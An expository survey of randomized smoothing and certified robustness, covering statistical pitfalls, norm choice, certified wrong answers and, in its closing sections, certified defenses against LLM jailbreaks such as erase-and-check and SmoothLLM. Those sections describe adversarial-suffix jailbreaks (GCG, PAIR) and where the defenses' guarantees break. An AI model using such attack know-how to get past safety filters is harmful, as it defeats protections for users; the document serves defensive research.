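A sound verifier's certificates are always true if the program has no bugs, but a smoothing certificate comes from a procedure that is wrong at most once in 1,000 times on average. That probability is the chance of an unlucky noise draw and doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. If the lower bound is correct, no attack within the radius can change g's answer. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, adds that a confidence interval gives no guarantee about an individual result after the fact. Once the program has drawn the noise, the certificate is either true or false, and the 99.9% confidence level describes the method that produced it.

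Smoothing has this uncertainty, but it works on much larger networks than deterministic certification does. Cohen and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-10 with networks that Wong and others had trained for deterministic certificates in the ℓ2 norm. Smoothing a network of the same small design certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and smoothing a 110-layer network certified more at every radius. The deterministic networks still have the practical advantage of needing only one run per prediction.

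Some versions of smoothing are deterministic. If the noise can take only a few values, a program can run the base classifier for each one and compute p exactly. Voráček notes that such "derandomized" methods don't estimate p, so they need no α.

### What α means for a whole test set

If α is 0.001 for each image, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5 among 500 images and at most 10 among 10,000, which is 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.

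The actual number could be higher than expected, but not by much. If the noise draws for different images are independent, the chance of more than three false certificates among 500 is below 0.2%, and the chance of more than 21 among 10,000 is below 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues give a general formula. Suppose the program certifies Y of m images. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true share of images on which g is correct and robust is at least

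(Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

With α and ρ both at 0.001, the formula lowers a result of 49% on 500 images to 48.0%, and a result of 43% on 10,000 images to 42.8%. Cohen and colleagues judged the correction negligible and left it out of their main results, which they called "approximate" certified accuracy. That seems fair for 10,000 images, but for 500 the correction is a full percentage point, which is large enough to keep in mind when two methods differ by less than that.

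These limits are also pessimistic. A certificate at radius 0.5 is false only if the true radius is below 0.5, and the program is very unlikely to issue one if the true radius is much smaller. In Voráček's example, a label's true share is 50%, and the program has to decide whether it is above or below 40%. With only 1,000 votes, the chance of a wrong answer is about two in a billion. Most false certificates therefore overstate the radius only slightly. Even when a certificate is false, there may be no adversarial example within the certified radius, because the theorem assumes the worst possible base classifier.

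A much smaller α reduces most radii only slightly. For the image with 99,000 votes, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 2.29σ to 2.27σ and the cap from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The chance of even one false certificate across 10,000 images would then be at most 1%. People who want to claim that every certificate in the test set is true can therefore do so with radii that are only a few hundredths of σ smaller on most images.

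### What breaks the guarantee

Researchers can safely keep the best result from several sound verifiers, but with smoothing each new attempt is another chance to be wrong. This brings back researcher degrees of freedom, though they are easier to control than the choice of attack because researchers can calculate the added risk of error.

The simplest abuse is to rerun the program with new random seeds and keep the largest radius for each image. After k runs, the chance that at least one bound is too high can reach 1 − (1 − α)^k, or about 1% for ten runs and 63% for 1,000. Ten runs on each of 10,000 images would raise the limit on expected false certificates from 10 to about 100, or 1% of the images. The reported radius would change much less. For an image with a true share of 99%, the best of ten runs typically gives 2.31σ instead of 2.29σ, still below the true 2.33σ. Most certificates would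 remain true, but the stated failure probability of 0.1% would be wrong.

The standard correction is the union bound, by which the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. Anyone who plans ten runs can allow each a failure probability of α/10 and then keep the best. Planning one run of a million votes is better still. At the original α, it gives about 2.31σ for the same image and has a cap of 4.35σ, compared with 3.74σ for the ten corrected runs.

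Reusing samples causes a similar problem. If the program uses the same votes to pick the top label and to bound its probability, the chance of a false certificate doubles for an image whose two top labels each have a true probability of one half, because either label can get a lucky majority. Drawing fresh votes for the bound prevents this. Reusing the same noise on different images is less harmful, because each certificate still has a failure probability of at most α and the expected number of false certificates doesn't change. But the failures are no longer independent and may come in clusters, so the formula for the whole test set no longer applies.

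The program must also divide α more carefully if it bounds the runner-up's probability separately to certify a larger radius. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, explain that dividing α by two is not enough, because the votes determine which two labels come first and second. The safe correction is to divide α by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. Their method uses the first sample to sort the labels into a few groups and divides α by the number of groups. They list Voráček's paper among those that divided α incorrectly. This criticism does not apply to the sequential methods described below, which need only the top label's probability.

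The base classifier must not change during the count either. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give the example of a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 after that. It would earn unanimous votes and large radii for the first ten images and then contradict them. (They also built classifiers that exploit rounding errors to earn false certificates, but for the ordinary classifiers they tested, correcting for rounding made no substantial difference.)

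### Stopping early

Drawing a fixed 100,000 votes is wasteful for most images. A few dozen votes may be enough to show that an image has no clear majority. In other cases, 100,000 votes fall just short, and the natural response is to draw more. Voráček explains that the standard procedure doesn't allow this because the first test has already used all of α, leaving none for a second test.

Someone who recomputes the ordinary bound after every vote and stops as soon as it is high enough runs thousands of tests, each at the full α. If there is no limit on the number of votes, this procedure will almost certainly produce a false bound eventually, because random fluctuations in the vote share shrink slightly more slowly than the width of the ordinary interval.

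One correction is to plan the stopping points. In a scheme that Voráček describes, Horváth and colleagues try to certify an image with 100 votes, then with 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 if necessary, and allow each attempt a quarter of α. Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that all contain the true share at once with probability at least 1 − α, however long the sampling continues. He gives two ways to build them:

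- The program checks the bound after 1, 2, 4, 8 votes and so on, and spends α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on at successive checks. These amounts add up to α even if the checks never end. Around 100,000 votes, a check gets about α/300, which is affordable because the radius depends so weakly on α.
- The program plays an imaginary betting game for each possible value of the true share, with odds that would be fair if that value were correct. It starts with one unit of money. In a fair game, the chance of ever holding 1/α units is at most α, so the program rules out any value whose game reaches 1,000 units. This limit covers the whole length of the game, so the program can check after every vote.

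To decide whether CIFAR-10 images were robust at radius 0.5, the betting method needed 531 votes on average, compared with 1,976 for Horváth and colleagues' scheme. At radius 2 it needed 2,130, compared with 4,623. The savings apply to testing whether an image is robust at one chosen radius, which is the test used to compute certified accuracy. They don't increase the certified radius of an image that has already passed.

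Voráček's paper also introduces a choice, because it corrects the slightly too cautious Clopper-Pearson bound by adding a random number, w, between 0 and 1 to the calculation. For a unanimous vote, the formula gives a lower bound of (α/w)^(1/N). With 100,000 votes, w = 0.5 gives a radius of 3.84σ and w = 0.01 gives 4.07σ, while any w below 0.001 gives an infinite radius. The method is valid if the program draws w once. But redrawing it requires no further runs of the network, so a careful report would fix the seed in advance.

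### Choosing a noise level for each image

An image far from any other class can tolerate a lot of noise and would get a larger radius from a larger σ, but an image near a boundary needs a small σ to get the right label at all. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) therefore choose σ for each image by gradient ascent on the estimated radius, then draw fresh noise at that level and apply the usual formula. This improved certified accuracy at radius 0.5 over the best earlier method by 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet without retraining the networks, and by 9% and 6% when they also used the technique in training.

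Fresh noise solves the statistical problem, but the certificate doesn't cover a classifier that chooses σ from its input. The theorem compares g at one picture with g at a nearby picture under the same σ, and such a classifier may choose a different σ for the nearby picture. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that, for this reason, the standard certificate does not apply.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) constructed a case where such a certificate is false. The inputs are points in a plane, and the base classifier returns 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), the certified radius keeps growing with more noise, because so few of the noisy copies land in the circle. With σ = 20, the certificate for label 0 already extends more than 70 from that point, so it covers the origin. But at the origin, a search that starts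 from σ = 0.25 keeps σ small, and the smoothed classifier returns 1.

They also showed that the problem gets worse as the number of pixel values grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with σ = 0.5 almost all noisy copies lie in a thin shell about 27.7 ± 0.35 away from the original. Reducing σ by 5% moves the shell inward by 1.4, so the old and new shells hardly overlap, and votes at one noise level are little help in predicting votes at the other. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999, the worst-case argument certifies nothing if a neighboring image's σ is less than 95.3% of the original image's σ. For ImageNet the threshold is 99.4%.

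Súkeník and colleagues think a noisy search run separately for each image is very unlikely to stay within such narrow limits. They did not present a false certificate on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so nobody knows how many of the published radii are wrong. But their counterexample shows that the method doesn't prove those radii correct.

Alfarra and colleagues' repair gives the classifier a memory of each picture it has certified, along with the picture's label and certified region. If a new picture falls inside a stored region, it gets the stored label, and the program trims any new region that would overlap a stored one with a different label. This prevents contradictions by construction, but it also makes the answers depend on the order in which pictures arrive, so two phones with different memories could give different labels to the same picture. Wang and colleagues proposed a similar scheme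 in 2021, with a fixed σ inside each region, and Súkeník and colleagues object to its dependence on order too.

Their most serious objection is that the memory would make almost any radius "valid". Alfarra and colleagues report that regions with different labels never overlapped in their experiments, so the repair left every radius unchanged. But test images are so far apart that Súkeník and colleagues estimate one could assign a radius of 4 or 5 to every CIFAR-10 test image, without any calculation, and still see no overlaps. By that standard, certified accuracy at radius 4 would equal ordinary accuracy, whereas the best classifier in the table above has a certified accuracy of 14% at radius 1.5. The memory keeps the classifier consistent with its past answers, which is a much weaker property than robustness to untried changes.

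Súkeník and colleagues also give a method that is valid without a memory. It sets σ by a fixed rule, based on an image's average distance to its 20 nearest training images, and limits how fast σ can change. At the slower of the two rates they tested, σ can change by about 1% per unit of ℓ2 distance. The program computes the radius for the least favorable change in σ that the limit allows. For the same σ and p at an image, this radius cannot exceed the ordinary one, so any gain must come from giving some images more noise. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, the method certified more images than constant noise did at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly at radii near the cap, and generally did worse at 0.5. Numerical problems kept them from using it on ImageNet, and they concluded that varying the noise by input has limited potential to improve on a constant σ.

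## Choosing the norm and the radius

A certificate covers every attack inside the stated threat model and none outside it, and researchers usually choose the threat model for their own claims. They can improve a certified result by choosing a smaller radius, though not by running a weak attack. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT, for example, has 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. A reader who saw only the first figure would think much better of the method.

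Readers can at least see the norm and radius behind a certified accuracy, whereas they can't tell from "50% accuracy under attack" how hard anyone searched for attacks. But they still need to do some arithmetic to work out whether that norm and radius cover the attacks they are worried about.

### Converting between norms

Suppose an image has d pixel values and δ is a change whose largest effect on any single value is m, so ‖δ‖∞ = m. The squared ℓ2 norm adds up d squares. One of them is m² and none is larger, so the total lies between m² and dm². Taking square roots gives

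‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The right-hand inequality implies that a certificate with ℓ2 radius R covers every change of ℓ∞ size up to R/√d. To cover every change of ℓ∞ size up to ε, the ℓ2 radius must be at least ε√d, because changing every pixel value by ε produces a change of that ℓ2 size.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 values, and √3072 is about 55.4. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.0090, or 2.3/255. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

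The loss is just as large in the other direction. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.031, because an attacker could put the whole change on one value. So an ℓ2 certificate at 0.5 and an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 protect against largely different changes, and neither implies the other. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule for ℓp norms, which take the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the changes. A radius of r in the ℓp norm guarantees a radius of r × min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) in the ℓq norm. For p = 2 and q = ∞, where 1/q is 0, this gives r/√d again.

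The ℓ∞ radius that a given ℓ2 radius guarantees shrinks as pictures get larger. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only a third of one brightness level, which permits no change to a picture stored in whole levels. Randomized smoothing with 100,000 votes can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most 3.81σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying ImageNet pictures at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 by conversion would therefore take a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

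Other kinds of noise don't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that when noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel value, Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice for dependence on d, even for ℓp norms with p > 2. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) finds in experiments on CIFAR-10 that the certified ℓ∞ radius is proportional to σ/√d.

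The choice of norm affects which methods look better. Smoothing did better than deterministic networks in Cohen and colleagues' ℓ2 comparison, but deterministic methods do better at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) converted published smoothing results for CIFAR-10 to ℓ∞ and found a certified accuracy of at most 26%, compared with about 34% for its own interval-based method. The gap has not closed since. The best smoothing method that Sun and colleagues compared in 2025 certified 23.1% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, just large enough for the ℓ2 ball to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The deterministic methods AD-CERT and SortNet certify 35.84% and 40.39% at that ℓ∞ radius.

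At 2/255 the results are much closer. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) lists 62.6% for smoothing, the best result of any method at the time, and AD-CERT now reaches 65.08%. At 16/255, converted smoothing falls to 10%, which a classifier could match by giving every picture the same answer.

These comparisons are a little unfair to smoothing. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) points out that converting an ℓ2 certificate gives only a lower bound on ℓ∞ certified accuracy. A smoothed classifier may withstand ℓ∞ changes that lie outside its certified ℓ2 ball, but nobody has proved that it does.

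### How the radius can pick the winner

Even within one norm, the best method at a small radius may be a poor one at a large radius. Sun and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 classifiers from several training methods at three noise levels (σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0). Gaussian training, the simplest method, trains the base classifier on noisy pictures. CAT-RS, a later method, treats easy and hard pictures differently during training. The table shows certified accuracy for these two methods, first with σ fixed at 0.5 and then with the σ that gives the best result at each radius.

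| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius it guarantees | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | CAT-RS, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian, best σ | CAT-RS, best σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68.7% | 62.3% | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 57.6% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 45.7% | 50.5% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 23.7% | 38.5% | 23.8% | 38.5% |
| 1.75 | 8.1/255 | 4.8% | 20.6% | 9.2% | 22.0% |

At σ = 0.5, Gaussian training is slightly ahead at radius 0.25 and almost 15 points behind at 1.0. Someone promoting either method could pick a radius at which it wins, and every certificate behind the figure would be valid. At this noise level, four of the seven methods compared lead at some radius. Gaussian training leads at radius 0, SmoothAdv at 0.25, CAT-RS at 0.5 and 0.75, and Sun and colleagues' own method from 1.0 up.

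With σ = 0.5, a certificate at radius 0.25 needs the right label to win about 69% of the votes, while one at radius 1.0 needs about 98%. Sun and colleagues found that the newer training methods produce more near-unanimous votes than Gaussian training, but also more pictures on which the right label gets hardly any votes. The reversal occurs because the first effect helps at large radii and the second hurts at small ones. This trade-off doesn't show in average certified radius, the field's usual summary measure, because it combines all radii into one figure.

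The small lead at radius 0.25 also depends on which Gaussian-trained network is used for the comparison. Elsewhere in the same paper, Sun and colleagues list another with the same noise level and 54.9% certified accuracy at that radius, which would put CAT-RS ahead. The gap at 1.0 is far too large for such a substitution to reverse.

Sun and colleagues recommend fixing a radius first and then reporting the best certified accuracy that each method achieves at any noise level. At radius 0.25, Gaussian training leads when both methods use σ = 0.5, but someone interested in that radius would choose σ = 0.25, where both methods do much better and CAT-RS leads 68.1% to 66.7%. Gaussian training is then ahead only at radius 0, where certified accuracy is ordinary accuracy.

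*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) plots the best result over four noise levels at each radius. Such a plot is a fair way to compare training methods, but no classifier with a single noise level matches all of it. Fixing the radius first avoids this problem because the reported figure then comes from one noise level.

The choice of radius can change which method looks better, unless one method has higher certified accuracy at every radius. Only three of the 13 smoothing papers that Sun and colleagues surveyed had improved certified accuracy at every radius.

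### Who should fix the radius

The remedy fails if inventors choose the radius after seeing the whole table. Somebody should set it before the results are in, preferably somebody with no stake in the method. For a deployed system, this should be whoever is responsible for its security, because they can best judge what an attacker can do. In research, the organizers of a benchmark can set the radius or, failing that, authors can keep to the customary values. The usual ℓ∞ radii for CIFAR-10, 2/255 and 8/255, may not match any real attacker, but they are older than most of the methods now tested at them, so nobody chose them to make those methods look good.

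The data impose an upper limit on the radius. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are 1.0 apart in the ℓ2 norm. At any radius above 0.5, the picture halfway between them is within the radius of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, therefore assume that pictures with different true labels are at least twice the radius apart, and they cite earlier work that found this to hold on standard datasets. In practice the limit is too high to narrow the choice much. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 test images are far enough apart for ℓ2 radii of 4 or 5, much larger than any in the table above.

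Human perception sets a tighter limit. Researchers originally kept norms small because people can't see such changes, so a classifier should ignore them too. But a number like "ℓ2 radius 2" means little by itself. Cullen and colleagues note that this radius around a given picture might include every other picture in one dataset and none in another. They ask researchers to publish enough context for users to interpret the radius.

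The choice of norm should depend on the attacker as well. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that norm limits are too weak in one respect and too strong in another. Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, and few of them can set every pixel to any value they like. Still, Mangal and colleagues defend these limits because a proof needs an exact definition of the permitted changes, and they doubt that anyone can define "looks the same" exactly. If a second network judged similarity, an attacker could try to fool both networks at once. Some changes outside the usual norms do allow an exact limit. A rotation moves almost every pixel value, for instance, but researchers can bound its angle instead. (Text needs other limits again, such as the number of words an attacker may replace.)

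### Certified radii smaller than the attack

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, uses two language models with 8 billion parameters each to classify records of network traffic as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. An attacker who wants to disguise malicious traffic can directly set some of the numbers in a record, such as packet sizes and port numbers, but not those that depend on the server's replies. Li therefore adds noise only to the numbers the attacker can set directly, of which there are 14, 25 or 27, depending on the dataset.

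In Li's threat model, the attacker may change each of these 14 numbers by up to 0.05 on a normalized scale, which is an ℓ∞ limit, but the main results are certified accuracies at ℓ2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15. An ℓ2 radius of 0.05 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.05/√14 ≈ 0.013, about a quarter of the attacker's limit. Covering every allowed change requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.187. Li acknowledges that the two reported radii "do not fully cover" the attacker's budget and gives the certified accuracy at the radius that does.

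| Dataset | ℓ2 radius needed | LLaMA3-8B, certified at 0.05 | LLaMA3-8B, at the needed radius | Qwen3-8B, certified at 0.05 | Qwen3-8B, at the needed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.187 | 76.2% | 69.4% | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.250 | 81.7% | 65.0% | 100% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.260 | 75.6% | 65.5% | 69.0% | 64.9% |

The correction lowers accuracy by up to 17 points. The RT-IoT2022 row also depends on training with extra noisy copies of each record. With the standard training used for the other rows, certified accuracy on that dataset was below 4% at the needed radius.

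This is how authors ought to handle a mismatch between norms, and Li puts the converted figures for the first two datasets in the abstract. A reader could still easily miss the problem, because one of the paper's tables puts the success of attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 beside certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05. The two norms allow different sets of changes at the same value, and Li warns that the comparison is only a consistency check.

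The converted figures cover only the smallest of the three budgets in Li's threat model, which also includes 0.15 and 0.30. At the table's settings of σ = 0.25 and 200 votes per record, no certified radius can exceed about 0.46. A budget of 0.15 needs a radius of at least 0.56, so certified accuracy at that radius would be zero in every case. Li also tested higher noise levels, at which certificates could reach that radius.

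The choice of which numbers to protect also matters. Li leaves out those that an attacker can influence only indirectly, such as a connection's average data rate. But altering packet sizes may well change that average, and the certificate doesn't cover a change to both. Protecting fewer numbers also makes the conversion easier, since √d is smaller.

### Certified wrong answers

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies once a classifier is in use and nobody knows the right label. A certificate gives a distance from the picture the classifier receives within which the label stays the same. If an attacker has already changed the picture enough to get a wrong label, the certificate surrounds the altered picture and protects the wrong label. They conclude that the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether someone has tampered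 with the input, as the same four researchers and Shijie Liu had already argued in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023).

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that this can happen in practice. Its "Shadow Attack" resembles PGD, but instead of limiting the norm of the change, it penalizes changes that are jagged, shift the overall color balance, or affect the red, green and blue values differently. The result is often a soft pattern of lighter and darker areas, like a shadow, which is large in any norm but easy to overlook. To attack a smoothed classifier, the program looks for a change that makes the base classifier return the same wrong label on as many noisy copies as possible, so that the wrong label wins by a large majority.

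On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had larger certified radii on average than the untouched ones at all four noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the average was 0.65 for altered pictures and 0.47 for untouched ones. A system that treated a larger radius as a sign of reliability would therefore have rated the attacker's pictures as more reliable on average. The ImageNet results were mixed. The averages were almost equal at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.5 the altered pictures averaged 0.38 and the untouched ones 0.61. To save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only 10 of the possible wrong labels for each ImageNet picture, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

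The attack also worked on networks with interval-based certificates. In tests on eight such networks, trained on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, an average of 29% of unaltered pictures had the right label and a certificate, while 33% of altered pictures had a wrong label and a certificate.

None of these certificates is false, as Ghiasi and colleagues say. The altered picture lies outside the original's certified region, so the original's certificate never covered it. The altered picture's own certificate is also correct, since small further changes would leave the wrong label in place.

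The attack illustrates Cullen and colleagues' other main objection, that an attacker can use a change the norm doesn't cover. Since one successful attack is enough, a defender has to block every kind of change, including rotations of the picture and changes that are small in a different norm from the certified one.

### What the guarantee is still worth

The objection about wrong answers doesn't affect certified accuracy on labeled test images. That figure counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly, so a certified wrong answer counts as a failure. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has a certified accuracy of only 10%. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest possible adversarial example when the true label is known. They point out that the true label is known in many academic papers but not in a deployed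 system.

Mangal and colleagues show that a classifier's expected accuracy on new pictures under attack is at least its expected certified accuracy. This holds if the pictures come from the same source as the test set, the attacker changes each one only within the certified norm and radius, and no permitted change alters the true label. The certified accuracy measured on a test set estimates this minimum, with the usual sampling error.

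Mangal and colleagues also prove a result for live inputs. Suppose a system answers only when it can certify the picture it has received at radius ε, and the attacker can't make changes larger than ε. The original picture then lies inside the certified region, so it has the same label as the one received. Any tampering therefore hasn't changed the answer, though the answer may still be wrong if the classifier mislabels the original. This doesn't contradict Cullen and colleagues, because the two papers make different assumptions about the attacker. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack shows what can happen when the attacker exceeds ε.

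Certifying live inputs also requires a larger radius. Suppose a picture's label is constant out to exactly ε. An attacker can move the picture toward the edge of that region, where the label is still right but a different label is now less than ε away, and the system will refuse to answer. A picture is sure to remain robust at radius ε after any permitted change only if its label is constant out to 2ε. Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can use such refusals to make a system less useful. They also consider most methods, including smoothing, too slow to certify every input in a running system. They make an exception for networks with a known limit on how fast their outputs can change, because these need only a quick check.

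Cullen and colleagues agree that a limited guarantee still improves security, but they worry that words like "certified" and "guarantee" will lead users to expect more protection than they get and to neglect other defenses, so that certification becomes "security theater". They support this claim about users' behavior mainly with an argument about how papers describe certificates, and they call for research on what users expect.

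Mangal and colleagues present robustness to small norm-limited changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. That seems right, because a classifier that fails under changes too small to see is unlikely to be safe against an attacker with more freedom. But passing this test is weak evidence of safety against other attacks. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that norm robustness can improve robustness to other kinds of change. However, when Ghiasi and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers, the less restricted version of their attack succeeded on every validation image for which the classifier gave an answer.

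## Defining the permitted changes when the input is text

A norm measures a change by subtracting one input from another, which doesn't work for text. Words aren't numbers, and a sentence with an extra word no longer lines up with the original. Norms also work poorly for computer files, even though every byte is a number. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, point out that a norm limit permits fractional bytes, which don't exist, and excludes a file in which one inserted byte has shifted everything after it. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise, which the smoothing theorem requires, isn't well defined for text either.

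Changes to text can also be noticeable. Someone trying to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot has nobody to hide the changes from, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) observe in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, and the added text can be longer than the request. Even small changes can alter the meaning. "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word, so a sentiment classifier that gives both the same label must be wrong about one of them.

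Researchers have replaced norms with several other limits:

- **Suffix length.** The attacker may add up to a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end of a prompt, but can't alter the rest.
- **Number of edits.** Hamming distance counts only substitutions, while edit distance also counts insertions and deletions.
- **A region in embedding space.** A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a norm can limit changes to those numbers.

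A certificate that covers only substitutions no longer applies if an attacker inserts a single word. Embeddings make it possible to measure changes to text with norms, but attackers change words, and changing even one word can move its embedding a long way. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel* that embedding-space certificates typically do not cover even one edit. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) found in *CERT-ED* that the certificates from one such method, TextCRS, guarantee an edit distance of zero for any text longer than two words.

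### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, a defense by Kumar and colleagues, uses a safety filter, a classifier that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The defense runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on up to a maximum erase length d. If the filter flags any version, erase-and-check labels the prompt harmful.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the filter flags a certain harmful request, and an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is the original request, which the filter flags. The proof works for any such suffix, even if the filter is easy to fool. When Kumar and colleagues ran one of their filters on whole prompts only, an automated attack cut its detection rate to zero with 12 added tokens.

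A suffix of 20 tokens requires up to 21 runs of the filter, one for the full prompt and 20 for the shortened versions. The number rises steeply if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. The table shows the maximum number of runs for a 15-token request with 20 added tokens.

| Where the attacker may add the tokens | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | 511 |
| Separately, anywhere | about 29 billion |

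In the last case, Kumar and colleagues tested erase lengths of up to six tokens, which took 28 seconds per prompt.

If the filter misses the original request, the proof doesn't apply. Certified accuracy on harmful prompts therefore equals the filter's accuracy on the unaltered prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% for a filter built on the language model Llama 2, using 520 requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. A smaller classifier they trained for the task caught all 120 AdvBench requests held back for testing, though its true rate could still be as low as 97.5% at 95% confidence. The threat model doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request until the filter misses it.

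The 92% doesn't depend on d, so researchers could claim protection against suffixes of 1,000 tokens without lowering it. A filter that flagged every prompt would have 100% certified accuracy at any length. A large d or an overcautious filter leads to more false alarms, which the certificate doesn't cover. With d = 20, erase-and-check labeled 97% of safe prompts correctly with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with the trained classifier. But ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and they were easy; a typical one was about supply and demand. They also averaged only about 15 tokens, so most had fewer than 20 shortened versions to check. False alarms could be much more common on long prompts or on innocent questions about dangerous subjects.

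Erase-and-check can label a prompt harmful on the basis of a single flag because attackers gain little from making a safe prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues proved that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a majority vote to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. The defense makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. A judge program then decides which responses are harmful. SmoothLLM returns a harmful response only if more than half of all the responses are harmful.

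The guarantee assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix change and works if fewer do. Let s be the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix. The attack then fails on each copy with probability s, and the vote blocks it with probability

Σ C(N, t) sᵗ(1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

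where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 in Robey and colleagues' data had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, s is about 0.78, and a vote of ten copies blocks the attack 99% of the time.

This calculation covers every suffix that breaks after k changes, but not every suffix of a given length. Nobody can tell whether suffixes from a future attack will break that easily. Robey and colleagues supported the assumption that they break with measurements on suffixes from GCG, an automated attack. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to one model and 51% to another, and randomly changing 10% of the suffix cut its success rate below 1% for some types of change.

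Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models. The attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, and one of their fitted curves levels off at about 4% instead of reaching zero. They therefore assume only that an attack still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes. In their worked example, an organization wants to block at least 95% of GCG-style attacks on Llama 2. It accepts an ε of 5%, finds from GCG measurements that k must be 6, and uses ten copies.

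Estimating the assumption from chosen attacks makes the guarantee depend on which attacks are chosen. Fitting k and ε to fragile attacks gives a stronger guarantee than fitting them to sturdy ones, just as testing with a weak attack gives a higher accuracy under attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes the prompts, would need a larger k for the same ε. They acknowledge that their fitted curves may not apply beyond the attacks and models they tested.

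An average success rate over many suffixes also can't show whether the formula's assumption holds. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix works on 5% of altered copies, which is close to what the formula assumes, and a vote of ten would almost always block such a suffix. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 works on every copy, and no number of votes would stop that one.

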